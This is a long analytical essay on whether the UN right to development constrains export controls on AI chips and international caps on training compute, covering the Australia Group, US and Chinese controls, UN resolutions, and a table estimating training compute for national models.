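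The Australia Group grew out of the Iran-Iraq War. UN investigators confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons, and it emerged that Iraq was trying to build its chemical industry with help from mostly unwitting engineering companies. In August 1984 Australia put controls on eight chemicals that Iraq wanted, and fourteen other countries imposed similar ones. Because the lists differed, buyers could shop around, so the fifteen governments met in June 1985 to align them. This history reasonably supports coordination among suppliers, since buyers mostly turn to another supplier when only one applies a control.

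Australia objected mainly that the resolution's premise was false. It claimed there was no evidence that any exporting state had ever refused a sale for peaceful purposes because it belonged to one of these groups. But this is close to true by definition. A licensing office refuses an export when it judges the risk of diversion to a weapons programme too high, so it doesn't consider the sale clearly peaceful, even if the buyer only meant to make fertiliser.

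It also warned that the resolution could backfire and reduce access. If these groups had to admit every state, including those that want chemical or nuclear weapons, their members would stop sharing sensitive information. Licensing officers would then know less about buyers, become more cautious and refuse more sales, including harmless ones. This seems right for a group that depends on confidential intelligence. The softer demand in 2024 for groups that are "inclusive, in line with their respective mandates" suggests that China's diplomats had at least noticed the problem.

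Australia's two other objections were that states have a sovereign right to regulate exports for their own security, and that development belongs in the Assembly's economic committee instead of the First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The objection about the forum has some force. The Assembly's annual resolution on the right to development goes through the Third Committee, so different diplomats have developed the two sets of texts separately, using largely different vocabularies.

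Other Western governments cited studies finding that countries with export controls trade more in high-technology goods. This is weak evidence that controls do no harm, because a country with a large high-technology industry has more reason to adopt them. But SIPRI notes that supply controls are only one of many obstacles and that sanctions often matter more. Neither side has produced much evidence on how many hospitals, factories or universities went without equipment because of controls.

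Most of this debate is only indirectly about AI. Australia was defending agreed lists meant to stop chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The American controls on AI chips go well beyond those lists, and a government could, without contradiction, support the Australia Group and think the chip controls excessive.

### The American chip rules and China's reply

On 2 December 2024, the same day the Assembly adopted resolution 79/80, the US Commerce Department announced new restrictions on China's ability to make advanced chips. Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, said the aim was to "impair the PRC's ability to indigenize the production of advanced technologies". Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, left out the rest of her sentence, which limited the aim to technologies that pose a risk to American national security. Even in full, the sentence is an unusually direct statement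 that the United States wanted to prevent another country from building an indigenous capability, which goes further than keeping particular chips from its army.

Two days later Hua Chunying, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, asked on X what made the United States think it could deprive China or other countries of their "legitimate right to development". She came closer than anyone else in this dispute to invoking the right itself against a control on AI hardware, although she described it as a right of countries.

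The American defence, as SIPRI summarises it, is that China's policy of "military–civil fusion" passes civilian advances on to its armed forces. If the policy works as American officials describe, any sale to a civilian buyer in China might become a sale to its defence industry. This is a serious argument for controls on China, but it would apply to almost any useful technology. American officials have also weakened it by saying openly that they use export controls to stay ahead of other countries in key technologies. A military reason could justify withholding a chip from people who would benefit from it, but a wish to stay ahead is much harder to defend to them.

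In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration extended chip controls to most of the world. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three groups:

- **The United States and 18 allies**, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could buy advanced AI chips with few limits.
- **Roughly 120 other countries** could buy them under national quotas, by default about 50,000 advanced chips per country up to 2027. Small orders, of up to about 1,700 chips, didn't count towards the quota. A government could raise its quota through an agreement with Washington, and companies that met American security standards could qualify for more. India, Brazil, Kenya, Singapore and Switzerland were all in this group.
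- **About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes**, including China, Russia and Iran, remained essentially barred.

The rule also covered weights, the parameters of trained models. An exporter would need a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with exceptions for companies from the allied countries. Models with published weights were exempt. The threshold was about sixteen times the training compute of Apertus, the Swiss model, so the control on weights targeted frontier models and did not affect ordinary national ones.

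On 14 January, China's foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to the new US export rules by saying that the United States was imposing a hierarchy based on countries' closeness to Washington. He said the purpose was to deprive many developing countries, including China, of "the right to technological progress and development", and that AI should not become a "game for wealthy countries and individuals" (Mo, 2025, *China voices opposition to US new export rules*).

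Guo was right about the hierarchy. No African or Latin American country was in the top group. But wealth doesn't explain the groups very well, since Switzerland and Singapore are richer than most of the favoured allies and still faced quotas. "Deprive" was also too strong a word for most of the countries he claimed to speak for. Kenya could have bought far more chips under its quota than it was likely to use by 2027, though it lost the assurance that it could buy more later without asking Washington. China was different because earlier controls had already cut it off from the best chips.

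The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". The decision freed the middle group from its quotas. The concern about diplomatic relations resembled Guo's complaint about hierarchy, but nobody in the administration conceded that those countries had a right to the chips. The older controls on China stayed in place.

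### China's own controls

China also makes heavy use of export controls. Giovanna Maletta and Fei Su, writing for SIPRI in April 2026, describe how it built up its system after 2020, while it was sponsoring the resolutions. A 2020 law and 2024 regulations gave it control lists, blacklists of foreign companies and the power to require licences for goods that other countries make with Chinese materials. The United States had been the only other country to claim such power over goods made abroad, and China had strongly criticised it for doing so.

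Since 2023 China has required export licences for a growing list of critical materials, including rare earths, in which it has a near monopoly. Some of these materials are not generally considered to have military uses. In December 2024, when the Assembly adopted China's third resolution, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In January 2026 it banned exports of all dual-use items to military users in Japan, after the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. It added more than 50 entities to its "unreliable entity" list in 2025, up from four in 2024.

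These measures also affected countries outside the dispute. European importers reported long waits for licences and requests for photographs of their production lines, and Maletta and Su write that in some cases the licensing requirements amounted to a ban. An electronics factory in a poor country could face the same difficulties. If it is wrong for the United States to impose undue restrictions on peaceful technology, some of China's restrictions look wrong too.

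The Chinese government doesn't see a contradiction. It says its controls protect national security and, in Japan's case, prevent rearmament. The United States justifies its chip controls in much the same way. Many of China's measures were also retaliation, which makes them easier to understand, but they hurt people who had nothing to do with the original dispute.

All of this weakens China's standing to complain more than it weakens the argument itself. A Kenyan clinic has the same interest in getting a processor whether or not China withholds gallium. But China's conduct gives other governments a good reason to look for a principle that would restrain both countries.

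### The clause on attacks on research sites

In December 2025 the Assembly added an unusual passage to resolution 80/207, its annual resolution on the right to development. The Assembly linked human rights to peace and security, and concluded that "attacks on research and development sites undermine national progress" towards enjoying the right. A government that fears an attack on its AI laboratories might cite this passage.

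The earliest known version of the clause is in Uganda's draft resolution of 25 September 2025 for the Human Rights Council. Uganda submitted the draft on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries. It doesn't identify the member that wanted the clause or give a reason for it. On 6 October the Council adopted its resolution on the right to development by 28 votes to 14, with 5 abstentions, according to the UN's voting record.

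Iran is the most likely source of the clause. It belongs to the Movement, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. In a UN disarmament debate that October, Iran (2025) condemned "military aggression against peaceful nuclear activities", an idea very close to the one in the clause. This is an inference from timing and shared concerns, and another member could have drafted the clause. The wording would also cover Israeli losses, such as the laboratories at the Weizmann Institute that an Iranian missile damaged in June 2025.

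The clause concerns attacks, so it doesn't help a country that merely can't buy chips, and it probably had nothing to do with AI. It could become relevant to enforcement, because some writers on AI risk have proposed that states should be willing, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb a data centre where someone is training a dangerous model. A government attacked in this way could cite resolution 80/207, but the UN Charter's ban on the use of force would be a much stronger objection.

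### What governments said in 2026

Xi Jinping gave his most prominent speech on the subject in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, at China's annual AI conference. In the official text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", to help the Global South build its capacity, and to prevent a "new historical injustice" in AI. He didn't mention the right to development. He said that AI must always remain under human control and that governments should refine their measures to "forestall loss of control".

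*China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reported that before the conference, 29 countries, including Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement with China to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. One consultant interviewed for the article saw the organization as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University, similarly described the conference as Beijing's opportunity to pitch an alternative model of AI development.

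Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes over five years, centres for applying AI in several regions, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning system. These are useful offers, and the weather system might well save lives, but its users would depend on a Chinese supplier. The training could help a country adapt models or eventually build its own. Xi didn't promise chips, but he encouraged open-source development, and Chinese companies already publish strong models that others can adapt.

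At the Security Council that September, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, made a different demand. According to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026), she said developing countries can't be reduced to "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and shouldn't simply receive standards they had little part in shaping. She warned against reproducing the economic imbalances of earlier decades. Doudou Thiam made a similar complaint in 1966, and Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, still fits his description of a seller of raw materials.

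John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, also worried about dependence on technologies and rules from elsewhere, but he blamed poor governance of AI, which is closer to a request for regulation than a complaint about it. Bangladesh's foreign minister, who chaired the debate, said that 128 delegations had addressed AI, up from five delegations four years earlier.

Donald Trump dismissed the risks of AI as a "hoax". This makes it awkward for his government to defend chip controls as protection against catastrophe, and leaves it mainly with the military argument and the wish to stay ahead in AI.

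The UN's account of the 23 September meeting for the Declaration's fortieth anniversary, republished by allAfrica (2026), includes no demand to lift chip controls, although the meeting was an obvious place to invoke the right against technology controls. According to the account, António Guterres, the Secretary-General, said that AI could improve lives but could also drive exclusion and division. GICJ, a non-governmental human rights organisation in Geneva, has asked for AI governance based on human rights so that the technology doesn't worsen global inequality.

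The Assembly adopted China's fourth peaceful-uses resolution on 4 December that year, Beijing time, forty years to the day after it adopted the Declaration. China's foreign ministry had said after the committee vote that the text urged states to avoid restrictions inconsistent with their own international obligations, according to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), a Chinese news report. Guo connected the resolution to the rapid development of AI and condemned those who build a "technology iron curtain" with export controls, 万 and 曹 (2026) reported for China's state news agency in *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*. In their report, he doesn't mention the anniversary or the Declaration.

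### Would any of them oppose an equal limit?

The texts that do cite the Declaration, the Non-Aligned Movement's resolutions and the speeches at the anniversary meeting, don't single out AI chip controls. The closest passage is in Uganda's draft, which welcomes discussion of "halting all measures that might have a negative impact on the right to development". That phrase could cover an embargo, but it could also cover many other measures.

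China's complaints about chip controls, such as Hua's and Guo's, use similar words but don't rely on the Declaration, and resolution 79/80 mentions the right only in passing. The complaints may not cite the Declaration simply because press briefings use loose language, but not citing it also helps Beijing avoid questions about the Declaration's conditions on participation and the fair distribution of benefits within China.

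Wagner and Briceño asked for a say in the rules and for less dependence. Guterres told the UN that AI was a question of who has power and who is denied it, and Xi called for cooperation and help with capacity. None of them claimed in these remarks that anyone had violated the right to development.

No one in these groups opposed a limit on AI that would apply equally to every country, and some of the texts suggest some support for one. In 2021 and 2024 the Assembly said that concerns about proliferation are "best addressed through multilaterally negotiated, universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory agreements". China's 2022 submission proposed exploring a new global regime in which countries could discuss "universally applicable export control rules and control lists". Wagner's objection to standards that others write would be much weaker against a standard that Congo had helped to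 write.

But these governments don't necessarily support a common cap on training. No one had proposed one to them, and the Assembly's preference for universal agreements was about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. China's submission also insisted that non-proliferation shouldn't hinder peaceful uses, and a government could make that argument against a cap too. Even a country that accepted equal rules in principle could make it if the cap were set just above what the leaders had already built.

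## Does the right cover building AI or only using it?

When Wagner told the Security Council that developing countries can't be reduced to mere users of technology designed elsewhere, she assumed that a people is entitled to more than the use of AI. A company that sells cheap AI services in Kinshasa would disagree. Both could cite article 1(1) of the Declaration, because a lawyer can stress any of its three verbs, "participate in, contribute to, and enjoy".

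### Three readings of article 1(1)

The wording allows at least three interpretations:

- **The benefits reading.** The right protects what people enjoy. If they have good access to AI services, it doesn't matter who built them.
- **The policy-space reading.** The right protects a government's freedom to choose a development strategy for its people. The government may choose to build AI, but nobody owes it the means.
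- **The capability reading.** The right protects indigenous capability itself. A people that can use AI but can't build or change it has lost something the Declaration promises, however good the service is.

Suppose a state bans chip sales to a country but lets its companies keep selling AI services there. On the benefits reading, the ban does little harm. On the policy-space reading, it is acceptable as long as the state only refuses to sell and doesn't stop other sellers. On the capability reading, the state needs to justify the ban.

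Article 8(1) best supports the benefits reading. It requires states to give everyone an equal chance to obtain basic resources such as food and housing, as well as schooling, health care, jobs and a fair share of income. These are things a person receives or uses, and technology isn't on the list. If a clinic's software detects a child's pneumonia early, the child benefits just as much whether the software was built in Nairobi or San Francisco.

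Lawyers normally assume that each word in a legal text adds something, but if the right covers only using AI, "participate" and "contribute" seem to add nothing to "enjoy". A supporter of that reading can reply that the object of all three verbs is development, not technology. A Kenyan nurse contributes to her country's development when she treats patients with the help of an American model, and voters participate in it when they elect the county government that pays her. This reply is sound up to a point, but the right still covers more than results. An AI service that a foreign donor designs and delivers on its own terms looks a little like the food aid that the African Commission thought insufficient in the Endorois case.

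The policy-space reading rests on article 2(3), which covers national development policies, and on the self-determination of peoples in article 1(2). Article 23 of the UN's 2007 declaration on the rights of indigenous peoples expresses a similar idea more directly, giving those peoples the right to set their own priorities and strategies for development. On this reading, a government may decide on its people's behalf that a national language model is worth more than a railway, and foreigners cannot veto the choice. However, Chad has the same freedom as Switzerland without the means that let Switzerland build its Apertus model. The reading also gives little effect to article 4(2), which calls international cooperation essential in providing developing countries with means and facilities. The Assembly would hardly have said this if nobody owed those countries anything.

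Supporters of the capability reading rely on the words "contribute to". They can also cite article 4(2), where the Assembly described cooperation as a complement to developing countries' own efforts, which on their view means that outside help should strengthen what a country does for itself. To apply this to AI, they need two more premises. The first is that a people can't contribute much to its own development unless it can make or change the tools its economy depends on. The second is that AI is becoming such a tool. The first premise is doubtful as a general rule. Denmark makes no airliners, and nobody thinks this shuts Danes out of their country's development. Supporters would therefore need a reason why the premise holds for AI in particular.

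### The right to science

Article 15(1)(b) of the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". Taken alone, those words almost perfectly fit the reading that people have a right only to the benefits of science. The committee of experts that monitors the Covenant read them more broadly in its General Comment 25 of 2020, concluding that people also have a right to participate in scientific progress. It relied partly on article 27 of the Universal Declaration of 1948, which gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement itself. The committee extended this right to amateurs who do science as well as professionals, and it thought people should have a part in decisions about the direction science takes.

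This considerably strengthens the capability reading. The committee read participation into a clause whose only verb is "enjoy", whereas the 1986 Declaration explicitly includes "participate in" and "contribute to". It would be odd to read the Declaration more narrowly than the Covenant.

The right to science also gives some protection to a person who wants to build. Under article 15(3), states undertake to respect the freedom that scientific research requires. If Kenya's government forbade a computer scientist in Nairobi to train a small model for Kikuyu, she could say that it had interfered with her freedom of research, and the government would have to justify itself. (The Covenant does allow limits, on conditions that matter a great deal for dangerous research.)

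This right is less useful to a government that wants chips, because it belongs to the scientist, and the state that owes her most is usually her own. The committee did write that developed states should help science in developing countries, for example by paying for education, research and training. But general comments aren't binding, though they carry authority, and the United States signed the Covenant in 1977 and has never ratified it. Japan and the Netherlands have ratified it, so a scientist would have a better legal argument against their controls on chip-making machines than against the American controls on chips. Even then, she would have to show that the duty to cooperate covers a particular machine.

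Participating in science also doesn't require owning the largest instruments. Physicists from dozens of countries that could never afford a particle collider do research at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva. They propose experiments, build parts of detectors and publish results. A shared AI laboratory could give researchers a similar role, with computer time and a vote on what to train. That would satisfy the right to take part in science fairly well, though it would disappoint a government that wanted the computers on its own soil.

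### Technology transfer, promised and refused

The clearest text in favour of building AI is article 13 of the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, which the General Assembly adopted in 1974, before the Declaration. Under the article, every state has the right to benefit from advances in science and technology. All states should facilitate developing countries' access to modern science, the transfer of technology to them, and "the creation of indigenous technology". Developed countries should also help them establish and strengthen their scientific and technological infrastructure, a provision that a country seeking a national computing centre could cite as strong support.

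But article 13 of the Charter requires proper regard for the legitimate interests of those who hold and supply technology, and a chip designer could rely on that qualification. Most of the industrial countries voted against the Charter or abstained. For that reason, René-Jean Dupuy, the arbitrator in a 1977 case between Libya and two American oil companies, treated its contested provisions as political aims rather than existing law. The case concerned the nationalisation of oil concessions, but his reasoning bears on article 13 because the states that owned the technology were largely those that had refused to support the Charter. Article 13 also gives rights to states, so it is better evidence of what developing countries wanted from a right to development than of a human right.

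Developing countries next tried to turn these aims into rules. From 1978 to 1985, a UN conference negotiated a code of conduct on the transfer of technology. The draft had a long list of terms that sellers should not put in contracts, including terms that stop buyers from doing research to adapt the technology to local conditions or from starting research on new products. This rule would have protected buyers' ability to learn from imported technology, which is closer to the capability reading than a duty to hand over machines would be.

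The governments never adopted the code. They disagreed about whether it should be binding, which country's law should govern the contracts, and how to judge a restrictive term. Industrial countries wanted to judge a term by whether it unreasonably restricted competition, and developing countries by whether it harmed their development. After 1985 the UN kept consulting for several years and then gave up.

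The code conference held its last session in 1985, and the Assembly adopted the Declaration the next year, with many of the same governments taking part in both. Rich states seem unlikely to have conceded in the vague words "means and facilities" what they had just refused in a detailed text. But the code they refused was about contracts between companies, and the two sides had agreed on parts of the draft. Its failure is strong evidence against a legal duty to transfer technology, but much weaker evidence about whether a state may actively prevent another people from developing its own.

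A binding rule came later, in Article 66.2 of the 1994 TRIPS agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property. It requires developed members, including the United States, to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries. Its stated purpose is to help those countries create "a sound and viable technological base", which amounts to indigenous capability. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is on the UN's list of least developed countries, so it could ask the United States what incentives it offers for transferring AI. Kenya and India aren't on the list. The duty is only to offer incentives, so a tax break that no chip company uses might satisfy it.

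### What the submissions on AI ask for

The Expert Mechanism examined AI in relation to culture. The UN Human Rights Office's *Call for input for EMRTD study* (2025) invited governments and organisations to contribute to the Mechanism's study. Its questions included what risks AI poses to cultural rights and whether regulation would protect them. According to UN Geneva (2025), Jordan, Venezuela, China, Ecuador, Nigeria and Pakistan spoke when the Mechanism discussed the subject that October. Speakers described AI's good and bad effects and their countries' efforts to regulate and promote it.

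Klentiana Mahmutaj, who chairs the Mechanism, prepared the study. She presented it in New York in April 2026, during a session on the Declaration's fortieth anniversary, and expert panellists responded to the draft on 22 April. The final text went to the UN Human Rights Council as document A/HRC/63/40. The study may influence how states interpret the Declaration, but its interpretation is not binding on them.

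Of the submissions, IT for Change and the Center for Global Digital Justice's *Joint Submission to the Call for Input for EMRTD Study* (2025) makes the strongest case for the capability reading. It argues from article 1 that cultural self-determination includes the right to shape one's way of life "through choices of scientific and technological progress". It compares countries that export data and import AI with colonies that exported raw cotton and imported textiles. It also argues that foreign-owned systems make poor countries more dependent and less able to learn, innovate and compete later.

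Two of its examples are about individual workers. A taxi driver's knowledge of local routes becomes worthless once an algorithm directs her. Farmers who know their soil and seeds follow advice from a company's platform, which may steer them towards the company's products. The farmers' loss seems more worrying, because the platform's owner profits from bad advice. But a navigation app built in Nairobi would make the driver's knowledge just as worthless, so her example shows that automation can destroy skills, but not that foreign ownership is to blame.

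The two organisations' demands are also milder than their diagnosis. They want developers to disclose training data, give communities whose data trained a model free or preferential access to it, and share revenue with them. They also want weaker trade secret protection and, in some cases, compulsory data sharing by large companies. These measures would help people who build small models, but access and revenue sharing mostly give communities benefits from AI rather than the ability to build it. The organisations also acknowledge that a similar arrangement for seeds has worked badly. A treaty on plant genetic resources gave seed companies easier access to farmers' seeds, but according to the submission, the companies didn't pay into the fund that was supposed to share the benefits.

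South Centre comes closer to the policy-space reading. It wants developing countries to remain free to write their own rules for AI, which is a freedom to regulate rather than to build. It also worries that dominant companies could hinder the local innovation and adaptation those countries need. It goes further on technology transfer, which it says should come without intellectual property barriers or "restrictive end-use requirements" that impede local innovation. If governments accepted that, an exporter could hardly sell a country chips on the condition that it not train models on them.

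Yet some of South Centre's best examples involve no large models. They include mobile tools that screen for tuberculosis in India, support for maternal care on remote Pacific islands, and diagnostic tools in Peru that work in Indigenous languages. Some of these run on ordinary devices, often without broadband. They are good evidence that adapting AI to local conditions matters, but they don't show that a country needs to train frontier models.

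Other civil society groups say little about who builds AI. APC, an international network with members mostly in the Global South, and Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, wrote the *Joint Submission for the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2025). According to CADE's *AI, cultural rights and development*, they argue that AI can support or undermine cultural expression depending on how people design, govern and deploy it, and they call for rights-based, feminist and culturally aware policies.

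*Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest scholarly treatment of this question. It first argues that people who design an AI system express their culture and use their freedom of research, so building AI can itself be an exercise of human rights. Nathan Walker, a co-author, also sat on the panel that responded to Mahmutaj's draft, according to the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Expert Panelist for UN Study on AI*.

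They then argue from inequality. Computing power, skilled workers and data are concentrated in rich countries, and societies that adopt AI early may gain an advantage that others can't easily overcome. Trade restrictions or legislation that keep individuals and nations out can count as obstacles to human rights. They conclude that individuals and nations should have equal opportunities to participate in "the development and use of AI", particularly in areas relevant to cultural rights and the right to development, and that nations should be free to choose their own strategies.

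This argument combines the capability and policy-space readings, and it is the most direct support in the literature for a right to build. But Kriebitz and colleagues move quickly from unequal resources to a duty of equal opportunity, without settling what equal opportunity means. It could mean that the same rules apply to everyone, in which case a common cap on training might satisfy it. It could also mean that everyone has the resources to compete, but restrictions don't cause that inequality and repealing them wouldn't fix it. Their emphasis on areas relevant to these rights also narrows the claim. It clearly covers a model that translates court documents into Quechua, but it may not cover a general model trained to outperform all others.

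They also describe the right as "not unconditional" and want more attention to the harm AI does, mainly through biased outputs, poor performance in some languages, and data centres that use scarce water. They concede that governments have made little progress in defining what the right to development requires of states on AI, which seems a fair description of the law.

### An offer of free use

Suppose a company and its government offer Ghana free, unlimited use of the world's best model, on condition that Ghana never trains its own. They guarantee that nobody can later raise the price, weaken the service or cut it off. This case helps separate the two readings because it removes the usual objection to foreign services, that the supplier has power over the customer. Any remaining objection must rest on the value of building AI. Real contracts already contain a weaker version of the condition.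 OpenAI's terms of use, for instance, have long forbidden customers to use its models' output to develop competing models.

If the right covers only the benefits of AI, Ghana should accept access to a foreign model instead of building its own. Its schools, courts and hospitals would have a better model than it could build, and it could spend the savings on teachers. The only doubt is about the quality of that access. Kriebitz and colleagues describe MELISSA, a European system that analyses pictures of meals to calculate insulin doses for people with diabetes. Its accuracy varies with eating habits, such as fasting during Ramadan. If a foreign model misjudged Ghanaian food, doctors in Kumasi would have to ask the supplier to fix it. A guarantee that covered corrections would meet this objection, but someone would have to decide which corrections the supplier must make, and the supplier would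 know more about the model than anyone in Ghana.

Under the policy-space reading, the decision is Ghana's. States give up freedoms in treaties all the time, and renting AI is as much a strategy as building it. The case would be different if the other government threatened to cut off trade unless Ghana signed. Even without a threat, a promise never to build is a problem because today's parliament would decide for every later one, and a state can't easily leave a treaty that has no exit clause. The Declaration also calls the right to development inalienable, which is hard to reconcile with giving up the choice permanently. A promise for ten years, or one that Ghana could withdraw from after giving notice, would be much easier to defend.

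Ghana's government would also be making a promise that binds other people, since it would have to stop universities and companies in Accra from training models. Ghana has ratified the Covenant that protects freedom of research, so the government would need to justify the restriction to its own scientists. Getting a good deal for the country is a poor justification, because the scientists would lose that freedom while others got most of the benefit.

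On the capability reading, Ghana has a complaint even if it signs willingly and everyone is better off for years. Its engineers would lose the chance to learn by building, while the other side kept training models. Ghana also could not undo the agreement if it came to dislike how the model answers questions about its history or politics. American officials would probably reject the same offer from China, even if the Chinese model were free and excellent.

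This is persuasive, but suppose a Ghanaian model would diagnose malaria less accurately than the foreign one. If the government refused the offer, some patients today would be worse off so that engineers and future citizens could keep an option open. Those patients hold the right to development too. Someone who prefers the capability reading has to explain why these patients should be worse off, or find an arrangement in which they aren't.

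A limit on training compute would avoid most of the conflict that a ban on training creates. Taken literally, a ban would also prohibit much adaptation, because engineers usually adapt a model by training it further. Suppose Ghanaian engineers took an open model with 8 billion parameters and trained it on another 200 billion tokens of text from West Africa and elsewhere. By the formula for training compute, this would take 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹¹), or about 10²² FLOP. If Ghana had promised only not to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, it could do this and even train a model the size of Apertus, giving up only larger models. Its complaint that it couldn't learn or correct mistakes would then be much weaker, though it could still object that others are allowed to train those larger models.

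### Is there a right to a particular technology?

Some people reject the capability reading outright because they think no human right attaches to a particular technology. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, argued this in a 2012 newspaper article, *Internet Access Is Not a Human Right*. He wrote that it was once hard to make a living without a horse, but what mattered was the right to make a living, not a right to a horse. Technologies change, so a right that named one would soon be outdated. By the same reasoning, people have a right to health and education, and AI is only one way to provide them.

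The usual reply is that AI is a general-purpose technology. Economists use this term for technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, that spread to most parts of the economy, keep improving and make many other inventions possible. Exclusion from electricity affects hospitals, schools, factories and newspapers at once, rather than one kind of treatment as with a medical device, so it can violate many rights even if no document mentions electricity. Kriebitz and colleagues ask whether some AI models will become so basic that leaving people out violates their rights. They mention the proposed rights to electricity and the internet as precedents, but add that human rights scholars have good reasons to be careful about inventing new rights.

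The reply answers Cerf well, but it supports a right to use AI rather than a right to build it. Kenya gets a large share of its electricity from geothermal plants, many of them with Japanese turbines. Kenyans would suffer badly without power, but they lose very little by not making the turbines. Kenya has still developed expertise while importing them, and its state generating company has drilled geothermal wells in Ethiopia and Djibouti. The more general a technology is, the stronger the case that everyone should be able to use it and learn to work with it, but a right to make the most advanced version needs a different argument.

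Regardless of how general AI is, its developers influence what users say and learn in a way that a turbine's maker does not. They decide which requests a model refuses, which languages it handles well, and which account of a disputed war it gives, and these decisions affect users every time they ask a question. IT for Change and the Center for Global Digital Justice describe a small example in which Kenya's State Department of Culture used AI-generated pictures of Maasai traditions. The pictures showed men wearing a neck bracelet that only women traditionally wear, and the department passed this mistake on to the public.

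This gives a people a real interest in controlling the AI it uses, which is the special reason the capability reading needed. That control mainly means being able to inspect and correct models and retrain them on local material. A Maasai organisation that wanted accurate pictures would need an open model, some computing power and a few thousand good photographs, but not a frontier data centre. So the Declaration's phrase "contribute to" gives good support to a claim to adapt AI, reasonable support to a claim to train national models, and very little to a claim to train at the frontier.

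Adaptation, however, depends on developers continuing to publish strong models. If they stopped, or if their governments made them stop, a country could keep control of the AI its people use only by training its own models. The case for a right to build would therefore be stronger if strong models were kept secret than it is now, when good open models are still available.

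## What would a limit on training take from a country behind the frontier?

The Declaration more strongly supports a claim to adapt AI or train national models than a claim to train at the frontier, so a limit on training compute is easiest to defend if it still allows national projects. Whether it does depends on the threshold. Published proposals would ban training above levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and most national models so far have used compute near the bottom of that range or below it.

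### Estimating a training run

The rule that training compute is about 6ND, or six operations per parameter per training token, makes it possible to place a model on this scale from two published figures. The Swiss project trained Apertus in two sizes on the same 15 trillion tokens. For the smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, the estimate is:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

A simple rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for training the larger Apertus model, which has 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, calculated the figure in more detail and got 6.74 × 10²⁴, about 7 per cent more. The rule leaves out some operations, such as those that compare the tokens in a passage with one another.

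*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) sets out a second method, which starts from the hardware. It multiplies the training time by the number of chips, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice, often about 30 per cent. The larger Apertus model took around 6 million chip-hours, or 2.16 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, on Nvidia processors that can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 30 per cent of peak speed, that makes 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two methods agree, which is useful for a treaty because inspectors who know how many chips ran and for how long can check what a developer declares.

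Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these N is the number in use. In 2026 Sarvam, an Indian company, released a model that uses about 10 billion of its 105 billion parameters for each token. Training it on 12 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly the same as the small Apertus.

### What the published caps would forbid

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the strictest limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers human extinction a likely result of building AI much smarter than people. Their draft agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP upwards. The limit for further training of an existing model would be 10²³ FLOP.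 They chose low figures because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and they think a cap set too high would do far more harm than one set too low.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the compute thresholds in other proposals. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP. Andrea Miotti and colleagues would regulate training from 10²⁵ FLOP and ban it above 10²⁷, as would Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI.

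The table shows whether a developer could legally train some existing models again under the two lower caps. For the first cap, it applies the approval rules in the MIRI draft.

| Model | Country | Training compute (FLOP) | Cap of 10²⁴ | Cap of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v3, 8 billion parameters (adaptation only) | Singapore | 1 × 10²² | Yes | Yes |
| EngGPT2 | Italy | 6 × 10²² | With approval | Yes |
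| Apertus, 8 billion | Switzerland | 7 × 10²³ | With approval | Yes |
| Sarvam, 105 billion | India | 7 × 10²³ | With approval | Yes |
| K-EXAONE | South Korea | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes |
| Falcon-H1, 34 billion | United Arab Emirates | 4 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 4 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120B | United States | 5 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes |
| Apertus, 70 billion | Switzerland | 7 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes |
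| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | United States | 4 × 10²⁵ | No | No |
| Grok 4 | United States | 5 × 10²⁶ | No | No |

The figures for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B come from Scher and colleagues, and the Grok 4 figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group. The rest are the developers' own totals or are calculated from the parameter and token counts they published.

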